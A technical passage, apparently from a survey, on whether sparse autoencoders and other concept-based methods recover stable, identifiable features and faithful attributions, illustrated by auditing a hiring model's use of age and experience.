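Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that the true directions, which they call features, are unique under five main conditions:

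- no feature has a negative value;
- only a small, fixed number of features are active in any input;
- features have a substantial average value when they are present;
- different directions are nearly perpendicular;
- no two features occur together too often.

The last condition is demanding. Among inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contains any other given feature must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. This threshold is 1 per cent for 10,000 features and 0.1 per cent for a million. Age and experience in résumés fail the condition, because nearly every résumé that reveals an applicant's age also reveals their experience. In simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the threshold of 1/16.

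Even then, the theorem allows a feature to split. Another valid dictionary might replace one direction for age with separate directions for people in their forties and fifties, and an audit of the larger dictionary would divide the attribution for age between them. The remaining error shrinks as n grows, but the theorem does not give its size for any particular dictionary.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified training procedure finds every feature, which is a stronger result than uniqueness. The proof requires random true directions, features of roughly similar frequency, a bias within a certain range and an extremely wide SAE. If three equally strong features are active at a time and each neuron fires on 1 per cent of inputs, their formula requires about a million neurons per feature, though their simulations succeeded with only a few. The proof also treats neurons as learning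 independently, whereas in ordinary training, once one neuron has learned a feature, having others learn it too does little to improve the reconstruction.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that features activate independently and that their directions are at least 90 degrees apart. In one example, three features lie along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. They sum to the activation (0.5, 0.2), for which the SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature, which was the strongest, has shrunk to a fifth of its value and the third has dropped to zero, so an explanation based on the largest entry would wrongly name the first.

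The SAE in this example has the correct dictionary but gets the code wrong, because the activation is the same whether the opposing features are 1.0 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0. No encoder could distinguish these cases. This largely reconciles the two papers, since Chen and colleagues prove that the directions can be recovered, and they exclude opposing pairs. An auditor needs both the directions and the code to be correct, because correct directions are little help in explaining one applicant's score if the code for that applicant is wrong.

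Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact in the limit where at most one feature is active at a time. They also state that the solution is then unique if the SAE has as many neurons as there are features. Uniqueness does not follow from their loss, which has no sparsity penalty. If four features lie along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), an SAE with these directions rebuilds every activation perfectly, but so does one with all four directions rotated by 45 degrees. The rotated SAE needs two neurons at 0.71 each to rebuild a feature of size 1, so a penalty on the sum of the code's entries would rule it out.

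One partial remedy is to give more weight in training to the parts of the activation that seem to mix fewer features. On the language model Pythia-160M, this raised an interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average. The score measures how well a second language model can use a written summary to predict when a neuron will fire. Recovering the true features might raise it, but so might learning other features that are easy to describe.

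### Recovering a few chosen concepts

An auditor who cares about age and experience doesn't need a complete dictionary. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) shows that comparing several datasets can recover just the chosen concepts. One dataset is a general collection, and the others are subsets of it, each selected by the value of one or more concepts, such as résumés from people aged around 30.

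The calculation is short for a single concept. Let u be an applicant's age, and suppose the selection favours ages near b, with Gaussian errors of variance σ². The log of the ratio between the selected and general densities is then −(u − b)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. For two selections centred on b₁ and b₂, the squared terms cancel, and the log of the ratio between their densities is

(b₁ − b₂)u/σ² + constant.

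A classifier trained to tell the two selections apart can estimate this quantity, which is age up to scale and a shift. The fifty-year-olds will also have more experience than the thirty-year-olds. Unlike in ICA, this correlation is not a problem, because at any given age the selection ignores experience.

For n concepts, n + 2 datasets are typically enough, including the general one. Five concepts need about seven datasets, even if the data depend on a thousand underlying variables, whereas earlier methods that recover all the variables would need about a thousand datasets. For every pair of concepts, there must also be one dataset selected on the first but not the second, and another selected on the second but not the first. The concepts must be linear in the underlying variables, but the data can depend on those variables non-linearly.

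In simulations with two to four concepts and up to eight underlying variables, the average correlation between recovered and true values ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. Rajendran and colleagues also applied their ideas to truthfulness in the language model LLaMA, raising its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7 to 29.5 per cent. For that experiment they assumed the model's training data was diverse enough to meet their conditions, so the gain is weak evidence for the theorem.

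The method gives the auditor a concept map, so an attribution still requires a choice of what else changes when age changes.

### Can an auditor check the assumptions?

The assumption that concepts add up linearly has some support. Klindt and colleagues found that a vision network's activation for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball was close to the sum of its activations for separate pictures of each. But a plain sum cannot record which property belongs to which object, so "a blue triangle and a red square" would have the same sum as "a red triangle and a blue square". Résumés are full of such pairings, such as dates with jobs. An auditor can test additivity only for concepts they already know how to vary.

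Independence is implausible for most facts about people. The auditor can reject the assumption if ICA's components are still dependent, but can't confirm it if they are independent, because they may be age and r instead of age and experience. The requirement that concepts not be Gaussian is more plausible, because the values of a concept absent from most texts have a large spike at zero. The auditor can look for such spikes in the components.

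The assumption of disjoint mechanisms suits images better than text. A graduation date of 1989 is evidence of both age and experience, so the two concepts affect the same word. Words are also discrete, so the auditor has to compute gradients with respect to the vectors that represent them. The auditor can measure whether the discovered directions respond to different words, but this doesn't establish that the true concepts do.

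Sparsity is plausible, since any one page concerns only a few of the concepts a model represents. A sparse code is not evidence of sparsity, though, when the auditor has set the number of active entries, as Cui and colleagues did in the Pythia experiment by fixing it at 32. Low coherence is less plausible, because related concepts such as "manager" and "director" probably have similar directions. The auditor can compute the coherence of a learned dictionary, but the theorem's condition applies to the true dictionary.

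The limit on co-occurrence is the least plausible condition in Chen and colleagues' theorem. For labelled concepts, it is fairly easy to test by counting how often they appear together. The exact limit depends on the unknown number of features, but age and experience would exceed it for any realistic number.

With several datasets, the auditor has more control because they can choose how to select the résumés. The main danger is selecting on more than the intended concept. If a recruiter picks "older" applicants partly by their long careers, the method will return a mixture of age and experience. The auditor can test for this on a sample with recorded ages. Among 45-year-olds, for example, experience should have the same distribution in the selected résumés as in the general collection.

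## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

An auditor cannot compare the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with the true one, but they can train another SAE on the same activations and see whether it finds the same features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) treats this agreement as a minimum requirement for interpreting a model's mechanisms. If an auditor explains a low score by an age feature that appears in one SAE but not the next, a court has little reason to accept the explanation.

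### An SAE as a fast, approximate solver

If the dictionary D were known, finding the code for an activation z would mean minimising |z − Dc| over all codes c with at most k non-zero entries. No efficient method solves this exactly in general, so classical methods search for an approximate solution for each activation. Orthogonal matching pursuit, for example, starts with the direction most similar to the activation. After each pick, it refits the weights of all the directions picked so far, subtracts their contribution from the activation, and picks the direction most similar to the remainder.

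An SAE replaces the search with one quick calculation. It has four parts:

- The encoder subtracts an offset b from the activation and multiplies the result by a matrix W, which gives one number per feature.
- A sparsifying step sets most of these numbers to zero. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest, while the older ReLU type removes the negative ones and relies on a sparsity penalty to shrink the rest.
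- The dictionary turns the resulting code back into an approximate activation, Dc + b.
- The loss measures the squared distance between the activation and this approximation, and training adjusts W, D and b to reduce it.

The calculation is fast because it ignores how the active features overlap. Suppose the features have the earlier directions for age, (1, 0), experience, (0, 1), and seniority, (1, 1)/√2, W contains the same directions, and k is 2. For the activation (2, 1), the encoder computes 2 for age, 1 for experience and 2.12 for seniority. The SAE keeps age and seniority and rebuilds the activation as (3.5, 1.5), which is too large because both features count the part they share. The correct weights for this pair are 1 and 1.41. Training can improve W, but the right correction depends on which features are active, so a single matrix can't be right for every combination.

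The loss also has many local minima, so training can end at different ones depending on the random starting weights and the order of the data.

### How often features reappear

Two dictionaries can contain the same features in different orders, so researchers usually pair their features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) counts a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by dictionary direction both give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

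Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 features, trained on the same layer of the language model Pythia-160M and differing only in their starting weights, shared 42 per cent of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

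Many of the unshared features were easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly accurately where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other run was active on small groups of characters inside longer words. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same feature.

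The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) describes inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE, so its dictionary had been incomplete. But the larger SAE's features often broke down into combinations of features from the smaller one, so they weren't basic units either.

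More training data makes SAE features more stable, but stable features take far more data than good reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B. With 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), one type of SAE rebuilt activations nearly as well as a version trained on 500 million, but shared only 2 per cent of its features with that version. With 50 million tokens, it shared 29 per cent. Runs with independent starting weights might agree even less. Two of the three matched pairs of features printed in the paper, from another type of SAE, have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had the same starting weights.

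Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two runs will agree as the amount of data grows if every dictionary with the lowest possible loss contains the same features and training finds one of those dictionaries. More data does not guarantee either condition.

Stability percentages from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the training procedure as well as the model. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 64 per cent of features in one layer of Pythia-70M reappeared in both of two other runs. On the same layer, Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found that standard SAEs shared less than 2 per cent of their features. They used a stricter definition of a shared feature, but even when they compared only dictionary directions, the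 figure was below 10 per cent. Their dictionary was also twice as large. Training length may explain more of the gap. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15 per cent after 50 million tokens to 76 per cent after a billion.

### Stable dictionaries can still give unstable codes

Explaining one applicant's score also requires the right code. Nelson and colleagues prove that codes can differ between runs even if every run learns exactly the same dictionary.

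For codes with two active features, their construction needs four directions in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), and the blends (1, κ) and (κ, 1) scaled to length 1, where κ is between 0 and 1. Either pair can rebuild any point in the plane. With κ = 0.5, the activation (1, 1) is one unit of each original direction or about 0.75 units of each blend. An encoder that always uses the original pair and one that always uses the blends have the same reconstruction error but no active features in common. If the original directions were age and experience, one run would attribute the score to them and the other to two blends of them.

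The theorem proves only that such dictionaries exist. All the directions in the construction lie in a k-dimensional space, so a dictionary like this would reconstruct the activations of most real layers badly. But the theorem does mean that an auditor can't infer stable codes from a stable dictionary without knowing more about the directions.

The restricted isometry property would be enough, but checking it for 4,096 features with 40 active would involve about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of features. Nelson and colleagues propose an approximate version that covers only sets that occur in the data. It combines the active features of any two inputs into one set S and requires |Dc|² to stay within a fraction δ of |c|² for every code c that uses only features in S.

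To measure how nearly this holds, they compute the matrix of inner products between the directions in S and take the average squared distance of its eigenvalues from 1. The eigenvalues all equal 1 if the directions are perpendicular. But the average can be small even when two directions are almost parallel. Suppose S has 80 features, all perpendicular except two with a cosine of 0.995, like age and experience in the earlier hiring example. Then δ is 0.995, which gives little protection against errors, yet the average is only 0.025. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on real networks had averages between 0.11 and 0.18.

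Their main theorem states that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if both meet these conditions:

- the approximate isometry condition holds with δ below 1;
- for every feature, some pair of inputs has only that feature in common, and no two features always occur together;
- codes with the same active features vary enough to fill some volume;
- the activations are bounded, and each code is the best fit for its active features;
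- the reconstruction error is below a certain limit for every input.

The proof is geometric. Activations with the same active features lie close to a flat patch that those features span. If both SAEs reconstruct these activations accurately, their patches must be nearly the same. Two patches that share one feature meet along a line in that feature's direction, so the direction must also be nearly the same in both SAEs. When Nelson and colleagues later translated their proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that their original condition on the variety of codes was too weak and replaced it with the one above.

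SAEs are currently far from meeting the condition on reconstruction error. For activations of length 1 and 40 active features, the proof allows an error of at most about 0.007, even if all the features are perpendicular. In the experiments on real networks, the error was typically between 0.4 and 0.5. The theorem helps explain what makes features stable, but it does not guarantee that any of these SAEs has stable features.

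The experiments tested three changes to a standard TopK SAE. The first allows negative codes, so the dictionary does not need separate directions for a concept and its opposite. The second adds an isometry penalty, which discourages overlap between directions that are active together. The third uses a five-step encoder, which revises the code repeatedly so it can correct for the remaining overlap.

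On artificial data with 4,096 known directions, the SAE with all three changes was almost perfectly stable. Its code overlap (the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either) was 0.997, compared with 0.113 for the standard SAE. The standard SAE was at a disadvantage because about half of the non-zero values in the true codes were negative. Allowing negative codes was enough to make the dictionaries similar (average cosine 0.935), but the code overlap was only 0.487. Applying orthogonal matching pursuit to the same dictionaries raised the overlap to 0.914, so the one-step encoder was the main obstacle to consistent codes.

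The results were quite different on Pythia-160M and on DINOv2, a model that processes images. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| SAE | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: dictionary similarity | Pythia: code overlap | DINOv2: squared error | DINOv2: dictionary similarity | DINOv2: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
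| Negative codes | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| Isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

On both models, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable codes, so an auditor who chose among these SAEs by reconstruction error would have picked the least stable one. On Pythia, two of its runs shared about 22 of their 40 active features, compared with 31 for the SAE that only allowed negative codes. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution.

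### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Runs may produce different features because they divide the same region of activation space differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this idea with 96 SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. For each feature in one run, they calculated the share of other runs that contained a similar direction, defined as a cosine of at least 0.7. This share averaged about 75 per cent. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. In a longer experiment, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

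Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and more of them responded to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro". Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But these are averages over general text, and a rarely active feature can have almost no effect on average and still change one applicant's score.

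The unstable features were more reproducible as a group than individually. The main directions that summarised them in one run summarised the unstable features from other runs almost as well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a 32-dimensional simulation, where 80 true directions could point anywhere and another 20 lay in a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the directions they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

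The earlier example of age and education shows why a claim about a plane can hold when a claim about one feature fails. Rotating the axes changed the attributions from −1 for age and +1 for education to 0 for u and +1.41 for v. Their squares still add up to 2, because the rotation does not change the length of the gradient in the plane. Removing the whole plane from the activation also has the same effect on the score whichever axes the SAE found. An auditor could therefore report how strongly the score depends on the plane, but not whether it depends on age.

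In this example, age and u also count as the same feature under the usual threshold of 0.7, because their cosine is 0.71, even though one has an attribution of −1 and the other has zero.

A claim about a subspace becomes less informative as the subspace grows. In GPT-2, the unstable features had an effective rank (roughly the number of dimensions they occupy) equal to 59 to 65 per cent of the layer's dimensions. A random direction would have about 60 per cent of its squared length in a subspace of that size, so finding part of the age direction there would mean little.

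### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which features would reappear in others. They used six statistics: how often a feature is active, how strongly it activates, how much worse the reconstruction is without it, the size of its encoder weights, its bias, and its crowding, which is the average cosine between its direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. The table shows their results for Pythia-70M. The accuracy columns give the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one, so 0.5 is chance.

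| Active features, k | Features stable across three runs | Accuracy with six statistics | Accuracy with frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 0.868 | 0.606 |
| 128 | 55.7% | 0.863 | 0.678 |
| 256 | 3.4% | 0.708 | 0.599 |

At k = 256, most features were never active, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent were stable.

An accuracy of 0.87 is good enough to screen a dictionary for doubtful features, but the predictor ranks about one pair in eight wrongly, which is too many to rely on it in court for a particular feature. The test was also easier than an audit would be, because it left out features that reappeared in only one of the two other runs. The predictor worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 its accuracy was 0.414, worse than chance, but rose to 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics.

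Crowding was the best single predictor of stability, but features in crowded regions were more stable, not less as Gerasimov and colleagues had expected. If instability came mainly from rotations within shared subspaces, these features should be less stable, because crowded regions would offer more ways to choose the directions. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the next-best candidates showed almost no correlation, so the features had not simply matched any nearby feature. This is evidence against rotation as a complete explanation. It doesn't rule out rotation among the unstable features, although Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown it to be the cause in every case.

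### Remedies and their costs

Several changes to SAE training increase agreement between runs, but nearly all have a substantial cost.

| Remedy | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the SAE's weights (Pythia-70M) | Shared features rise from under 2% to about 35% of those still in use | About 90% of features fall out of use |
| Ordered features (Gemma-2-2B) | The earliest features are more stable | Lower stability overall and slightly worse reconstruction |
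| Directions tied to data points (Pythia-160M) | Average distance between runs falls from 0.200 to 0.170 | Explained variance falls from 0.937 to 0.758 |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty instead of TopK (GPT-2) | Stable features rise from 52% to 81% | Explained variance falls from 0.892 to 0.833 |
| Pooling features from several runs (GPT-2) | Most features in the new dictionary are stable | The auditor has to train several SAEs first |

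Jedryszek and Crook tested the simplest method, a weight penalty that adds the squared size of the weights to the loss, as ridge regression does. In one comparison, the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. The percentages make the gain look much larger because only 1,699 of 16,384 features remained in use. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a smaller dictionary, but they have not compared the penalized SAE with an ordinary one of that size. An auditor would also need to check that the penalty had not removed a rare but relevant concept.

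In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) train an SAE to rebuild activations from its first feature alone, then from its first two, and so on, which pushes the most useful features to the front. They prove that the best solution recovers the true features in the right order if the dictionary's spark is more than twice the number of active features. That condition already makes the features unique, so the ordering only settles their positions. Compared with SAEs that order features in a few large groups, theirs was more stable on Gemma-2-2B over roughly the first 1,000 of 4,096 features, but less stable over the whole dictionary.

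The evidence is weakest for archetypal SAEs, which build each direction as a weighted average of cluster centres in the data. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the original tests had started every run from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. When they started an ordinary SAE from those centres, the distance between runs was only 0.112, and the explained variance was 0.914. In a separate experiment with random starts, archetypal dictionaries were still twice as far apart as ordinary ones after 50 million tokens. These results come from one layer of Pythia-160M, and the only image data came from one class, rabbits.

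Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where runs that start far apart converge. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the features. Runs that start from the same dictionary can agree because of the procedure rather than the data, just as two auditors who use the pseudo-inverse get the same equal split.

Pooling features from several runs seems the most promising remedy to use in an audit. Gerasimov and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the pool, kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE built from them. Its explained variance was close to that of a standard SAE. It scored slightly better on tests of how well its features match known concepts and descriptions, and slightly worse on two tests that remove features to change a classifier's output. The brief training also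 made some features less stable again.

### Whether instability is only a choice of basis

Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features a model really uses. A defender of SAEs could agree and still say that several divisions may be equally accurate. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts follow a curve or surface instead of a single direction. An SAE can represent such a concept with a small group of directions that span it, or with many features that each cover one part. For example, one run might represent every age with the same three directions, while another might use a separate feature for each decade.

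There is good evidence that SAEs capture something real about a model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that often fewer than half of features recur across seeds, while broader groups of related features may be more consistent. A different choice of basis can't explain all the disagreements, because changing the basis of a space adds no information, and Leask found larger dictionaries that contained information smaller ones lacked.

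The defence is also little help to an auditor assessing claims about single features. If one accurate dictionary has a feature for age and another does not, an attribution to that feature depends partly on the random seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss. For a claim about one applicant, the auditor should also report how many runs contain the feature, how many have it active on that applicant's résumé, and what threshold defines a match. The runs should differ in data order as well as starting weights. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the order fixed, which probably makes features easier to match.

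Even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the features are the ones the model uses, because every run has the same loss and sparsity level and can have the same errors. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues with a known dictionary, the directions in standard SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with those from other runs, but only 0.48 with the true directions. Lim and colleagues point out that matched features respond to the same inputs but may not play the same causal role in the model. For example, every run might find a feature for graduation dates even if changing that feature wouldn't change any applicant's score.

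## What a small reconstruction error guarantees and what it does not

Researchers usually judge concepts found without labels by how accurately they rebuild the model's activations. A low reconstruction error is weak evidence that another run would find the same concepts, since on Pythia-160M the SAE with the lowest error had the least stable codes. However, a low error does limit how much the rebuilt activations can change the model's output, and Kůr and colleagues calculate that limit.

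### From rebuilt activations to rebuilt scores

Their framework covers any method with an encoder E, which turns an activation z into a code, and a decoder D, which turns the code back into an approximate activation. Running the rest of the model, g, on this approximate activation produces a rebuilt score. Kůr and colleagues define four errors, each a root mean square over inputs:

- The reconstruction error is the distance between the activation and its rebuilt version.
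- The fidelity error is the difference between the model's score and the rebuilt score.
- The completeness error is the difference between the model's score and the best prediction of it that any function could make from the code alone.
- The additivity error is the difference between the rebuilt score and the sum of the concept attributions, plus a baseline (the rebuilt score for a code of zeros).

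The first three satisfy

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where L is the most that the score can change per unit change in the activation. If the score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, L is the length of the vector of weights.

The first inequality holds because decoding the code and applying g is one way to predict the score from the code, so the best predictor's error is no larger. The second holds because, for each input, the two scores differ by at most L times the distance between the two activations, and this bound is preserved when we square both sides, average over the inputs and take the square root.

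A reconstruction error of zero therefore makes the other two errors zero, but when it is small and not zero, L matters a great deal. Suppose the activation's two entries are independent across applicants and average zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A method that keeps only the first entry has a reconstruction error of 0.1 and explains 99 per cent of the activation's variance. If the score is z₁ + 10z₂, both entries contribute equally to the score's variance, so the rebuilt score misses half of it. The fidelity error is then 1.0, almost exactly the bound. If the score is z₁ alone, the fidelity error is zero. An auditor who knows only that the method explains 99 per cent of the variance cannot tell which case applies.

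### When attributions add up to the score

Kůr and colleagues analyse three ways of computing attributions from a code. Insertion starts from an all-zero code and measures how much the score changes when one concept takes its actual value. Occlusion starts from the full code and measures how much the score falls when one concept's value is set to zero. Gradient-times-input multiplies a concept's value by the rate at which the score changes with that value.

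If the rebuilt score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the code's entries, all three rules give each concept its weight times its value. These attributions and the constant then add up to the rebuilt score. The rebuilt score has this form when the decoder and the part of the model after the chosen layer are both linear, as the latter often is for the last layer of a classifier. The sum can still differ from the model's actual score by the fidelity error.

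This agreement no longer holds when concepts interact. Suppose experience raises a model's score only in combination with a degree, so that the rebuilt score is c₁c₂. An applicant with a value of 1 for both concepts scores 1. Insertion gives each concept 0, because neither raises the score without the other. Occlusion gives each concept 1, because removing either one reduces the score to 0, and gradient-times-input also gives each concept 1. The attributions add up to 0 or 2, so the additivity error is 1 under all three rules.

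Kůr and colleagues prove that the additivity error is at most M times the root mean square of |c|², where M measures how quickly the gradient of the rebuilt score can change. In this example M is 1 and |c|² is 2, so the bound is 2. Adding the fidelity error to this bound bounds the attribution error, which is the difference between the attributions' total and the model's actual score.

### Tests on an image classifier

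The researchers tested the bounds on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For each of three random seeds, they drew 25,000 images, using half to fit the concepts and half to measure the errors. They compared five methods, including PCA, an SAE and an autoencoder with a non-linear decoder, each with 5, 25 or 50 concepts.

Every fidelity error was well below its bound. Just before the final layer, the error was 25 to 27 per cent of the bound. At an earlier point, where the network still has separate activations for 49 positions in the image, it was 9 to 11 per cent. The reconstruction errors were spread over many directions, and the final layer is insensitive to most of those directions. At the earlier point, errors at different positions also partly cancelled when the network averaged over them. An auditor can't assume that another model's fidelity error will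 be this far below the bound, because a reconstruction error along the most sensitive direction would reach it.

Nobody can calculate the completeness error exactly, because it involves every possible function of the code. Kůr and colleagues instead trained alternative functions to predict the outputs from the codes. These functions reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9 per cent, so most of the missing information was probably absent from the codes rather than lost in decoding.

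For the four methods with linear decoders, the attributions summed to within 0.00002 of the rebuilt score, but the rebuilt score differed from the model's actual score by about 6. Checking the sum against the rebuilt score would therefore have been a misleading test of accuracy.

For the non-linear decoder, the bound on the attribution error was between about 1,700 and 2,700, while the actual errors were roughly 4 to 8. A bound hundreds of times too large gives an auditor no practical assurance. With 50 concepts, the occlusion attributions summed to a value closer to the model's actual score than the rebuilt score was, because the additivity error partly cancelled the fidelity error. The total can therefore be nearly correct even when both errors are substantial.

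### Earlier measures of what concepts leave out

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea of completeness in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They objected that a method could list ten concepts that influence a prediction without showing that those ten are enough to explain it. To calculate their completeness score, they train a small network to turn concept scores back into activations, run the rest of the model on those activations and measure its accuracy. The score is 0 if the accuracy is no better than guessing and 1 if it equals the original model's.

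In one example, a model checks whether an odd number of independent yes-or-no concepts are present. Someone who knows the values of all the concepts but one can only guess the answer, so the completeness score is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1. A concept that scores 0 on its own may therefore be necessary, and a long list of concepts may be useless for predicting the model's output if it is incomplete.

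Yeh and colleagues measure accuracy against the true labels, whereas Kůr and colleagues compare the rebuilt outputs with the model's own. The difference matters in an audit. If the model is wrong about 10 per cent of cases and its rebuilt version is wrong about a different 10 per cent, the completeness score is 1, even though the two disagree about 20 per cent of cases.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, measured the loss by making the explanation reversible. An earlier method grouped pieces of images into clusters, which left no good way to get back from the clusters to a prediction. Their method, ICE, factorises a matrix of activations V as

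V = SP + U,

where P contains the concept directions, S contains each concept's strength, and U is whatever the concepts fail to rebuild. If the final layer computes a weighted sum, the model's score is the concepts' contributions plus a contribution from U and a constant. ICE thus gives the missing part its own entry in the calculation.

Zhang and colleagues compared three factorisations and found that PCA reproduced the model's outputs best and clustering worst. Non-negative factorisation came close to PCA, and its concepts were easier for people to interpret. Zhang and colleagues also suggested deploying the rebuilt model in place of the original, which would make the explanation exact. With at least 30 concepts, this reduced accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent. An employer might reasonably accept that loss of accuracy, but replacing the model doesn't help an applicant whom the original has already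 rejected.

### Exact reconstruction with different attributions

Even when all four errors are zero, the attributions may not be unique. Take an activation of (2, 1) and a score equal to its first entry. If the concepts are the standard axes, the code is (2, 1) and the attributions are 2 and 0. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the code becomes about (2.12, 0.71). One unit of either new concept adds about 0.71 to the score, so the attributions are 1.5 and 0.5. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, and both sets of attributions add up to the score of 2.

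If the concept directions don't have to be perpendicular, the output can be split between the concepts in any way. Suppose the first concept keeps the direction (1, 0) and the second has the direction (t, 1). The code is then (2 − t, 1), and the attributions are 2 − t and t. Setting t = 5 gives −3 and +5. If someone named the first concept "age" and the second "experience", the applicant's age would have an attribution of +2 in one exact explanation (t = 0) and −3 in another (t = 5).

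Completeness does not narrow the choice of code either. Scrambling a code reversibly leaves the completeness error unchanged, because the best function for predicting the score can unscramble the code first. A code consisting only of the model's score would be perfectly complete but explain nothing. Kůr and colleagues say that their guarantees concern recovering the output, and that the meaning of the concepts must be evaluated separately.

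*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that sparsity and a small reconstruction error need not determine which features an SAE learns. In the simplest version of the argument, every activation is a positive multiple of one direction v. An SAE could use two features, each 80 degrees from v, on opposite sides of it in the plane containing v and a perpendicular direction u. Adding 2.88 units of each feature rebuilds one unit of v exactly, because their components along u cancel. A second SAE could do the same with a direction perpendicular to both v and u in place of u. Both SAEs would have zero reconstruction error and two active features, yet the cosine between any feature from one and any feature from the other would be only 0.03.

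Experiments on these features could also be misleading. Deleting one of the first SAE's two features leaves half a unit of v and adds 2.84 units of u, a direction in which the model's activations never varied. Any change in the output could come from this unnatural activation and reveal little about the deleted feature.

### How far two codes can differ

Two encoders can return different codes even with the same dictionary, as Nelson and colleagues proved, but accurate reconstruction can limit how far apart the codes are. Suppose that codes c and c′ each have at most k active concepts and each rebuild the activation z to within a distance e. By the triangle inequality, the two rebuilt activations are at most 2e apart:

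|Dc − Dc′| ≤ |Dc − z| + |z − Dc′| ≤ 2e.

The difference c − c′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so the restricted isometry property applies to it. If d is the dictionary's restricted isometry constant, then √(1 − d) × |c − c′| ≤ |D(c − c′)|. Combining the two gives

|c − c′| ≤ 2e / √(1 − d).

For e = 0.1, the codes can differ by at most 0.22 if d = 0.19, but by as much as 2 if d = 0.99. They can differ by the full 2 if, for example, the directions for age and experience have a cosine of 0.99. There is then an activation 0.1 away from both 1.41 units of age alone and 1.41 units of experience alone.

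By the formula, an auditor can make the code more certain by rebuilding the activation more accurately or by using directions that overlap less. For current SAEs on real networks, the formula still allows two codes to differ a lot. For activations of length 1 and an error of 0.45, typical of the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained, the limit is 1.0 even for a dictionary with d = 0.19, which doesn't rule out two codes with no active features in common.

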